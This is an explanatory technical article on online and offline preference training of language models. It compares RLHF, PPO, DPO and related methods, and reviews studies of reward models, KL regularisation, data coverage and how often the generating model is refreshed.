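# Online and offline preference training of language models, and RLHF without separate rounds

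## How preference training works and what "online" can mean

Preference training is usually the third stage in building a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then adjust it using judgements about which of two responses is better. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer.

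Developers can collect all the judgements before this last stage begins, collect them in successive rounds with retraining in between, or feed them in as they arrive while the model keeps changing. Researchers call the first arrangement "offline" and the last "online", but they use the terms so loosely that two teams at Google DeepMind have given nearly the same procedure opposite names.

### One prompt, two responses, one label

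In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. Suppose a model receives that post as its prompt and writes two summaries, one of which leaves out the request for tips. A person reads both and picks the one that includes the request. That choice is a preference label, and the released dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons.

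Turning picks into something a computer can optimise takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x,y), and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

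where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of three about 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points likewise stands for a chance of winning. Only the gap matters. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own.

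The model idealises raters by implying that they almost never err when one response is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their raters, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. Typically it is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise

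L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) ]

where y_w is the response the person chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and E averages over the dataset. Say the network already scores the chosen response one point higher. The loss on that pair is then 0.31. If it has the two the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong.

Once fitted, the reward model can score any response, including ones that no person has read. This is the reason for having one, but it also causes problems. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the summarisation work, describes the reward model as only a proxy, fitted to a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries. Pushing too hard for a high score eventually made the summaries worse, a problem usually called over-optimisation.

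### The objective, and its exact solution

The model in training is called the policy, written π: for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over responses. Because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it learned from, developers do not simply maximise the score. They maximise

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the responses y sampled from π. The second term is a leash. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy π_ref would rarely produce. The reference is usually the fine-tuned model from which training started, though a later section takes up other choices. The number β sets the price of drifting.

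According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and keeps its output close to the text the reward model was trained on. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, while their labellers judged whether it was cheerful or vividly descriptive.

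Unusually for an objective in deep learning, this one has a known exact optimum:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. For a single prompt, gather the terms of J under one logarithm and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also states the objective as a single distance to the best policy.

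The formula shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-reward responses. Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often and one scores a point higher. The optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response 73% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, it produces that response about 22,000 times as often as the other. A response that is a million times rarer than another under the reference model needs a reward about 14β higher to become equally likely, and one with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

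Nobody can compute this policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues approximated it for a small model by sampling many continuations and reweighting them, but this required too much computation once they allowed the policy to move far from the reference. Their trained policies fell well short of the approximate optimum after two million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

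The formula depends only on r, π_ref and β, not on where the training responses came from or the order in which the labels arrived. If those three stay fixed, every schedule has the same target, and schedules can differ only in how close they get to it and how quickly. Refitting the reward model or replacing the reference policy during training changes the target.

### How the main algorithms pursue the objective

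Most RLHF systems have approached the optimum by policy gradients, which amount to trial and scoring. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes that response more likely or less. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, reduces the whole family to one shape:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here θ is the model's weights, the gradient ∇ gives the direction to change them to make y more probable, and Ψ is a score for how good y was. The KL penalty can be included in Ψ by subtracting it from the reward. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate Ψ and how they keep an update from going too far.

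REINFORCE is the simplest of them. It sets Ψ to the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward, so that a mediocre response isn't made more likely just because its reward is positive. In its basic form, it uses each response for one update and then discards it, because the formula is an average over responses from the current policy, and the update changes that policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a variant in which Ψ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response beats a second response to the same prompt, minus one half.

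Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reuses each response. A frozen copy of the policy, π_old, writes a batch, and the live policy then takes several training steps on it. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch. For every token (a word or piece of a word), PPO computes the ratio π/π_old and multiplies it by an "advantage", which measures how much better the result was than expected. The expectation comes from a value model, typically another network about as large as the policy and trained alongside it. PPO also clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1, so pushing the policy beyond that band on one batch brings no gain. In total, PPO uses four large models: the policy, reference, reward model and value model.

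*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops PPO's value model. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers that score 1, 2, 3 and 6 get advantages of about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. In the *DeepSeekMath* runs, the policy wrote 64 answers per question and was updated only once on each batch before it wrote new answers.

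Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the closed-form solution around: if π is optimal for some reward, then that reward must be r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences, and the intractable Z(x) cancels. What remains is

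L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

This is the earlier reward-model loss, with the policy's own log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, most strongly on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. There is no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't need to generate responses during training because a file of labelled pairs is enough.

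The DPO loss can be applied to pairs of any age, although that convenience leads people to think of DPO as the offline method and PPO as the online one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a recipe for "online DPO" that samples several responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, applies the DPO loss to the best and worst as a pair, and repeats with new samples. Even ordinary DPO can start with fairly fresh data. In the outline that Rafailov and colleagues give, the reference model writes the responses that people then label. Practitioners download an existing dataset, often written by another model, mostly to save resources. When the model that wrote the dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between the two models.

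### Three questions inside one word

If the algorithm does not determine whether training is online, we need to ask three questions about the training run. A run may be online in one of these senses but not in another.

"Online" can mean that the responses come from a recent version of the model. Responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being updated. *BPO* (2024) calls a method online if it trains on samples from intermediate versions of the model, and on-policy only if the samples consistently come from the current one. *DeepSeekMath* also uses "online" and "offline" only to describe sampling.

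"Online" can refer to whether the labels are fresh. A new response is of limited use for learning what people want unless someone judges it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the book that contains Lambert's chapter, lists two main challenges with preference data: the need for data on the trained model's own output, and the cost and labour of collecting it.

Is the reward model still being updated? New labels can sit in a database for months before anyone refits the scorer to them.

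PPO against a frozen reward model is the case that most often causes confusion. The policy writes the responses minutes or seconds before learning from them, but the human feedback is old. Every judgement behind the scores was made before the run, about text that other models or an earlier version of this one produced. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, call this combination of new responses and old feedback online. They state that the reward model in their online arm was trained on the same preference dataset that the offline arm trained on directly. Both arms used the same loss, a relative of DPO called IPO, and differed only in the source of the responses.

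Reinforcement-learning theory does not settle whether PPO is online, because the answer depends on what counts as the environment. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines online learning as gathering data by interacting with an environment, and offline learning as using a fixed dataset with no further interaction. PPO is therefore online if the environment is the reward model, but offline if it is the people whose preferences the reward model stands in for. The monograph's third category, learning from a simulator that can be queried at will, arguably fits best, because a frozen reward model simulates labellers based on their judgements of older text.

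In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample two responses from the current model at each step, have a second language model pick the better one, and immediately train on that choice. In human evaluations on several tasks, this method outperformed both offline methods and RLHF. The labels are new at each step, but they come from an AI judge rather than a person. The judge's standard is also about as fixed as a frozen reward model's unless someone rewrites its instructions, which Guo and colleagues found to be an easy way to steer it.

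| Arrangement | Are the responses fresh? | Are the labels fresh? | Is the reward model still being updated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No, a fixed file of pairs | No | There is none |
| PPO against a frozen reward model | Yes | No; only the scores are new, and the human feedback predates the run | No |
| Online DPO with an AI judge | Yes | Yes, but from a model, with no new human feedback | There is none, and the judge stays fixed |
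| Training in rounds | The labelled ones are new once per round | Once per round | Between rounds only |
| Continuous training | Yes, to within a batch | Yes, to within a batch | Yes, with every batch |

The row for rounds doesn't show that a round using PPO involves two sets of responses. People label the first set, which comes from the last round's model. The policy writes the second set while it trains against the new reward model, so the second set is always more recent.

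### Offline, periodic and continuous training

Asghari and colleagues define the three schedules most clearly, because they ran all three on the same model with similar update rules. Labels arrive in T batches of 64 prompts, and each prompt gets one label, a choice between two responses.

In offline training, the starting model writes all the labelled responses, for all T batches. The developers then fit a reward model and optimise the policy against it, so the labelled responses and their labels are fixed before the policy changes. Offline DPO also fits this description, except that it skips the reward model. PPO against a frozen reward model counts as offline too, although it samples fresh responses from the changing policy and scores them with the finished reward model. Asghari and colleagues call this procedure "offline RLHF", while Tang and colleagues call such sampling online. Both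 usages are valid, since the first refers to how the human feedback is collected and the second to how the responses are sampled.

Periodic training divides the T batches into rounds. In each round, the latest policy is frozen and writes the responses to be labelled. The developers then fit a new reward model to all the labels so far and train a new policy against it. In this version, the reward model and the policy both restart from their original weights each round, so only the labels and the policy that writes the next responses carry over. Asghari and colleagues used rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. They note that shorter rounds help, but the computation required grows quickly. By the eighth round, the procedure has processed 36 rounds' worth of data (1 + 2 + … + 8), and halving the length of a round roughly doubles the total.

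Continuous training, which the paper calls online RLHF, discards nothing. The current policy writes a batch of responses. After these are labeled, the reward model takes a small training step, then the policy does, and the updated policy writes the next batch. With an added method for choosing which responses to label, this approach matched offline training on 200,000 labels using fewer than 20,000. A later section examines this result.

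The training is not strictly continuous, however, because the weights stay fixed while 64 choices are collected on 64 prompts. Much of the policy's learning also uses no new labels. After each labelled batch, the policy trains on a second batch of 64 prompts, using only the reward model's scores. A large reward model trained on real human feedback simulated the choices in place of people, so labels arrived without delay. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) says in a footnote that the methods it calls online are "only partially online", since they collect data in batches after each update and may mix in older responses.

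Periodic and continuous training differ by degree in two ways. The first is the number of labels collected between updates, which could be 64, 25,600 or any other number. The second is how much of the existing models each update keeps. A periodic scheme with rounds of a single batch would still differ from a continuous one, because it would rebuild both models from scratch each time. Many real systems fall in between. For example, *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that works in rounds but carries the policy forward and continues training the old reward model, with 10% of historical data mixed in.

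### Early history, 2017–2020

The field began with nearly continuous training and later moved away from it. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of one- to two-second video clips. Acting, labelling and reward fitting ran at the same time, with each process passing its results to the next. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, performance was poor and sometimes bizarre. In Pong, for example, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

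Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They kept sampling from the changing policy, kept at least a thousand requests waiting with the labellers, paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule, and refitted the reward model 19 times after the first fit. Collecting data online made no difference for tasks of pure style, but it seemed to help with summaries. Labellers preferred the online model's output to the offline model's on 64% of Reddit posts according to the results table, though the paper's introduction gives 71%. The team still decided not to do it again. A bug in any part halted everything, they could hardly debug one component while the others kept changing, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, some of that person's work might already have been used to train the reward model. They also blamed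 the set-up for a failure they had missed, a summariser that mostly copied whole sentences because labellers rewarded copying. They recommended collecting labels in large batches.

Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, did so a year later. They sent labellers large batches of comparisons and retrained on everything collected so far. The slower pace let them instruct labellers and check their work, and labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The summaries in each batch came from several sources, including the current policy. This is periodic training, run a little irregularly, though they describe it as moving "entirely to the offline setting".

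## Training on fixed responses versus the model's own

DPO moved further from live training than large batches had. Guo and colleagues tested an online version in 2024 that did better than standard DPO, but an AI judge also labeled each new response, so the improvement could have come from either the new responses or the new labels.

There is a decent argument that fresh responses alone should make no difference. Suppose a developer has 60,000 labelled pairs. A reward model fitted to those pairs contains no further information about people's tastes, and the policy's own responses add none. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, rules out gaining any by processing the data further. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved a sharper version in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. If the policy and the reward model can express the same set of reward functions,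 and training finds the exact optimum, then RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, however few pairs there are.

In practice online training usually comes out ahead, and researchers disagree about why.

### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues ran the original controlled comparison using T5X language models and four public datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers.

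People could not label every response that a changing policy might write, so the researchers trained a "golden" preference model to stand in for them. It had 11 billion parameters and learned from the original human labels. The researchers used it to relabel all the pairs and later to judge the results. Both arms started from the same relabelled pairs. In the offline arm, a policy with 770 million parameters trained on them directly. In the online arm, a second preference model of that size learned from the pairs and then labelled new ones as the policy wrote them. The golden model was not used to label these new pairs.

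Both arms minimised the IPO loss:

L_IPO = E[ (β·h − 1/2)² ], where h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The quantity h is the same gap that appears inside the DPO loss. Widening it always lowers the DPO loss a little, while the IPO loss is lowest when the gap is exactly 1/(2β). At their usual setting of β = 0.1, this target is 5, which means the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's should grow to about 150 times its starting value.

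Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They did not try to equalise computation, and online training uses more of it. For each saved checkpoint, they recorded the KL divergence and how often the policy beat a fixed, strong opponent on 2,048 prompts. They tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline but only one configuration online, so the tuning favoured offline training.

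With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. A later section covers this over-optimisation across rounds. At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The lead was clear on the summarisation and helpfulness datasets and smaller on the other two.

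### Five explanations put to the test

To test whether online training does better just because it sees more varied text, the team saved every pair from an online run, with its label and in its original order. An offline run on that sequence repeats the online run step for step, because the starting point and the data are the same. When they shuffled the sequence, most of the advantage disappeared, even though the pairs and labels were unchanged. The shuffled version came close to matching online training only on the Chatbot Arena data. A little shuffling did no harm, so the pairs need to be only roughly in step with the policy. The next section covers how far out of step they can be.

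Another possible explanation was that the fixed datasets contained too many mediocre responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues took the policy from the end of an online run, sampled both responses to every prompt from it, and had the golden model label the pairs. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved on the starting model. This also conflicts with the theory behind IPO, which predicts that the trained policy will improve on the policy that generated the data. Instead, it ended up far worse. They suspect that the usual assumption that the data covers every possible response doesn't hold.

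The third idea was about classification. A DPO or IPO policy can also classify pairs of responses, and a positive h means that it ranks the chosen response higher. The separate preference models were more accurate, at 70% to 90% on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate, and the online policies wrote the best responses while classifying the original pairs no better than chance. Both online and offline training also made the dataset's winning responses less likely than they had been at the start, with a larger drop in offline training. A policy can reduce the loss by lowering the probability of the winning response and lowering that of the losing response further. This improves its ranking of the pair without making it more likely to write the winning response.

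To test whether the contrast between chosen and rejected responses caused the gap between online and offline training, the team replaced IPO with a loss that ignores the rejected response and imitates the chosen one. Online training still led, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better. With this loss, training on the shuffled file roughly matched the online results, so data variety explains more of the gap here than it did under IPO.

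Finally, they enlarged the policy to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training shrank only slowly, and they could not tell whether it would close.

Offline training did work much better on pairs with at least one response from the starting model than on pairs written entirely by later policies, even when those policies differed greatly in quality. Training on pairs that include the starting model's responses resembles the start of an online run. The original datasets were already of this kind, because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on the responses in them, and this makes their main result more striking. A developer who downloads pairs written by unrelated models may face a larger gap between offline and online training than the one they measured.

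Their conclusion that sampling from the current policy is what matters rests mainly on ruling out several other explanations. They did not show a mechanism, but two groups of theorists have since proposed one.

### When a response is missing from the data

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, but the dataset contains only A and B. Raters choose A over B three times out of four. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy has tripled the odds of A against B. Both policies below do this.

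| Response | Starting model | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, usually chosen | 49.5% | 74.25% | 7.5% |
| B, usually rejected | 49.5% | 24.75% | 2.5% |
| C, absent from the data | 1% | 1% | 90% |

The developer wanted P. Q has the same DPO loss, but it writes C nine times out of ten, even though nobody has judged C. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so which policy training produces depends on how the network's weights link the three responses. If A and B are worded alike, an update that lowers B's probability may also lower A's, and the lost probability then goes to other responses, such as C.

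Online training with a KL penalty distinguishes P from Q. The divergence from the starting model is 0.13 for P and 3.8 for Q, and the penalty depends on the policy's own samples, so it grows as soon as the policy starts to produce C. Q would be optimal only if the reward model scored C more than six points above A. A reward model that is badly wrong about C could do that, but the DPO loss permits Q even without such an error.

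Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, made this precise with the idea of coverage. The starting model covers a policy π with constant C if, for every prompt and response,

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

The analysis assumes that the starting model wrote the dataset. DPO then needs global coverage, which means that, for some modest number C, no policy is more than C times as likely as the starting model to give any response. If the starting model gives some response once in a million tries, C must be at least a million, because some policy gives that response every time. Online RLHF needs this bound only for policies within a certain KL distance of the starting model. A policy that always gives the one-in-a-million response is at a distance of 13.8, so it may be outside that limit.

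The relevant distance is at most 2R/β, where the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. With scores between −1 and 1, the limit is 10 at β = 0.2, which excludes that policy, and 20 at β = 0.1, which does not. In both methods, the shortfall from the best policy grows with C times the square root of the error in the learned rewards, so RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's and can be far better.

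Song and colleagues' negative result is more extreme than the example in the table. They consider a starting model that never writes C, and construct a policy that reproduces people's true rewards for A and B almost perfectly but still gives C some probability. Its KL divergence from the starting model is infinite, and so is its loss on the objective that DPO is meant to optimise. Real language models give hardly any string a probability of exactly zero, so the practical worry is that the trained model drifts far from the starting model.

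Song and colleagues measured that drift by adding online sampling to DPO. Their hybrid, HyPO, trains on the fixed pairs but also samples new responses from the current policy, only to compute the KL penalty, without labelling or scoring them. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49 and the win rate rose from 44% to 50%. A smaller model improved by about four points. Sampling therefore helps even without new labels or scores, which is good evidence for the coverage account. HyPO still did worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues accept that their theory may not explain all of online training's advantage.

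Making an unseen response more likely is sometimes correct. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by shared features and left the best one out of the data, but both DPO and online training still found it. When the researchers removed the shared features, so that learning about one response revealed nothing about another, DPO made the unseen responses more likely on average, whether they were good or bad.

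*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes DPO training that was meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests but lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations contributed most to the problem, and removing them largely fixed it. Careful selection of fixed data can therefore also reduce the risk.

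The shuffled-file experiment rules out only a lack of variety in the data, since the file held everything that the online policy had written. The failure in the table is still possible, so the experiment doesn't count against coverage. An offline run on that file can drift towards text that the online run never produced, and no sample from it would reveal this during training.

### When judging is easier than writing

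Swamy and colleagues doubted that regularisation fully explained the gap between online and offline training, and they designed an experiment to exclude that explanation. Using Pythia models and the Reddit summaries, they trained a reward model from the same starting checkpoint and the same pairs as their offline DPO policy. For the online arm, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and applied DPO to the best and worst. Both arms used the same optimiser, settings and form of KL control. Online DPO still performed better, as judged by GPT-4o. Without new human labels, it also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and by more than a second pass over the old pairs did.

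Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO hardly changed the win rate, so more data of the same kind was not the reason. But the separate reward model predicted preferences on held-out pairs better than the DPO policy did, although the two had nearly the same architecture and were trained on the same data.

Their explanation starts from the fact that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Checking a path through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires the right turn at every junction. If judging responses is likewise easier than writing them, a simple reward model can capture the preferences. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. Online training then has to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward model, while offline training must use the same number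 of labels to search among all policies. The equivalence theorem still holds, but it ignores the difficulty of learning from limited data. With unlimited preference pairs, the gap between online and offline training should vanish.

If online training helps because judging is easier than writing, it should not help when judging is no easier. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. They first asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and online DPO added about one percentage point at most. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a reference summary appear in order. A judge that has learned the reference summary could write it out, so judging is no easier than writing, and online DPO added nothing. On ordinary summaries, it had led by 10 to 12 points however many of the labels they used.

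Those are good tests, but Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) later disputed the mechanism. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, they proved that a DPO-style policy can learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones without learning to generate correct ones. To score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ, it need only make correct answers exp(δ/β) times as likely as before. With δ and β both at 0.1, that factor is 2.7, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion would rise to only 2.7 in a billion.

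Razin and colleagues confirmed this on a puzzle whose solutions are very hard to produce, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The policy told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than a separate reward model, but never produced a valid route itself. They trace the usual weakness of DPO policies as judges to their reliance on particular words, which means that raising the score of one response may not raise the score of a paraphrase. In their tests, separate reward models were better at judging paraphrased and translated responses, while the DPO-style judges did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

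Neither null result helps to choose between these accounts. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so relying on them would do no harm there, and two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase. Both groups agree that, on ordinary text close to the training data, a separate reward model learns more from the same labels than a DPO policy does, so that part of the explanation seems safer. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) find that RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on what the policy and the reward model are unable to represent, which is another reason to expect no single method to win in every case.

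### How far fixed data can go

If part of online training's advantage comes from the separate reward model, offline training should be able to use one too. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They fit a preference model to the fixed pairs, then trained the policy on a blend of the original labels and that model's probabilities. A pair to which the preference model gives 60% therefore influences the policy less than one to which it gives 95%. The policy doesn't have to generate any responses during training.

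With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a simulated judge, ordinary DPO had an average win rate of 63.3% after 0.9 hours of training. The blended method reached 68.0% after 1.6 hours, and three iterations of DPO on the model's own responses reached 72.7% after 2.7 hours. The blended method gained only half as much over ordinary DPO as iterative DPO did, though Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable. The remaining 4.7-point gap is a rough estimate of what the model's own responses contributed in this one setting.

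When the researchers flipped 45% of the preference labels, iterative DPO fell to 11%, below ordinary DPO at 38% and the blended method at 40%. Iterative DPO depends entirely on the reward model to choose the best and worst responses, and a reward model trained on nearly random labels chooses badly. Few real datasets are that noisy. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO, but not the blended method.

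*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for fixed data on grounds of cost. Geng and colleagues started from the fine-tuned model behind Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter chat model whose developers had built their preference pairs with much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. Without using a judge, Geng and colleagues paired each response from a 3-billion-parameter model with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and labelled the larger model's response as better. DPO on these pairs matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks, although neither small model was stronger than the one being trained. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) similarly reports that, for reasoning, pairs from two weak models helped about as much as pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1.

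These results show that cheap fixed pairs can replace expensive ones, but they don't compare either kind with the model's own responses. One of the smaller experiments by Geng and colleagues also shows the risk of learning only from the difference between two responses. They trained a model to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two. Its average rose from about six headings to 81, and it turned nearly every word into a heading, which no answer in the data came close to doing.

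Some models do better when trained on fixed data than on their own responses. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with one pass of DPO on either a standard dataset or the model's own responses, and used the same preference model to label both. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark.

| Model | Before | After fixed data | After its own responses |
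|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from fixed ones, Zephyr gained less than half as much, and Phi-2 got worse. The order of training also mattered. After Zephyr had trained on the fixed data, a second pass on its own responses raised its score to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for more fixed data. Sun and colleagues infer that a model needs varied responses early in preference training, which its own samples lack, and high-quality responses at a later stage, when it can write them itself. With only three models and one benchmark, the boundary between the stages is uncertain, but the Zephyr result is hard to explain if either source is always better.

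In mathematics, too, the benefit of online training depends on the model's ability. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning finished slightly behind the best offline methods and used 46 times as much compute. At 1.5 billion parameters it scored highest, with 58.0% against 54.4% for imitation of worked solutions. The larger model solved enough problems by itself to learn from its own answers. The same reasoning applies to a chat model trained on human preferences rather than correct answers, which has little to learn from the best of its 25 attempts if all of them are poor.

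The policies in these comparisons have at most 11 billion parameters, so the comparisons are weak evidence about the largest current models. If a model's own responses are useful because the model is capable, the largest models would probably gain more from training on theirs.

Training on the model's own responses requires repeatedly generating and judging new ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common compromise, which is to sample a large batch from the current model before training starts or resumes, label it once, and mix it with older pairs. This keeps the simplicity of a fixed dataset and starts the model on responses close to its own, although they become less like its own with every update.

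## How often the generating model is refreshed

The synchronisation interval, s, is the number of training updates between refreshes of the generating model. A developer who samples one large batch from the current model and then trains on it has refreshed the generating model once, and could refresh it again after a thousand updates or after ten. The interval ranges from s = 1, where the generating model receives the newest weights after every update, to s = ∞, where the starting model generates every response, as in offline training.

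If the generating model is refreshed every s updates, it is identical to the model in training immediately after a refresh and s − 1 updates behind it at the last update before the next refresh. The responses used for training are therefore (s − 1)/2 updates stale on average, or about 50 updates when s = 100.

The interval describes only the responses, so a run with s = 1 may still rely entirely on old human judgements.

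### From offline to online in steps

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta varied s in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on instruction following and mathematics. For instruction following, they used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A frozen reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several responses to each prompt, and DPO trained on the best and worst. For mathematics, they used problems from the NuminaMath dataset. A program checked the answers, and each training pair contained a correct answer and an incorrect one. They ran GRPO only at s = 1 because they considered its theory unclear for responses from an older version of the model.

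| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO, s = ∞ | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | unstable | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
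| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Math500 scores are percentages of correct answers. The other columns come from two chat benchmarks, with the model that judged the responses in brackets.

In mathematics, refreshing the generating model every 100 updates (s = 100) gave the whole benefit of online training. The scores for s = 100, 10 and 1 are too close to rank, with standard errors of a little over one point. In instruction following, refreshing every 10 updates gave more than 90% of the gain from offline to online training on three of the four measures. On the fourth, Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, it gave only about 40% of the gain, but refreshing every 5 updates gave nearly all of it.

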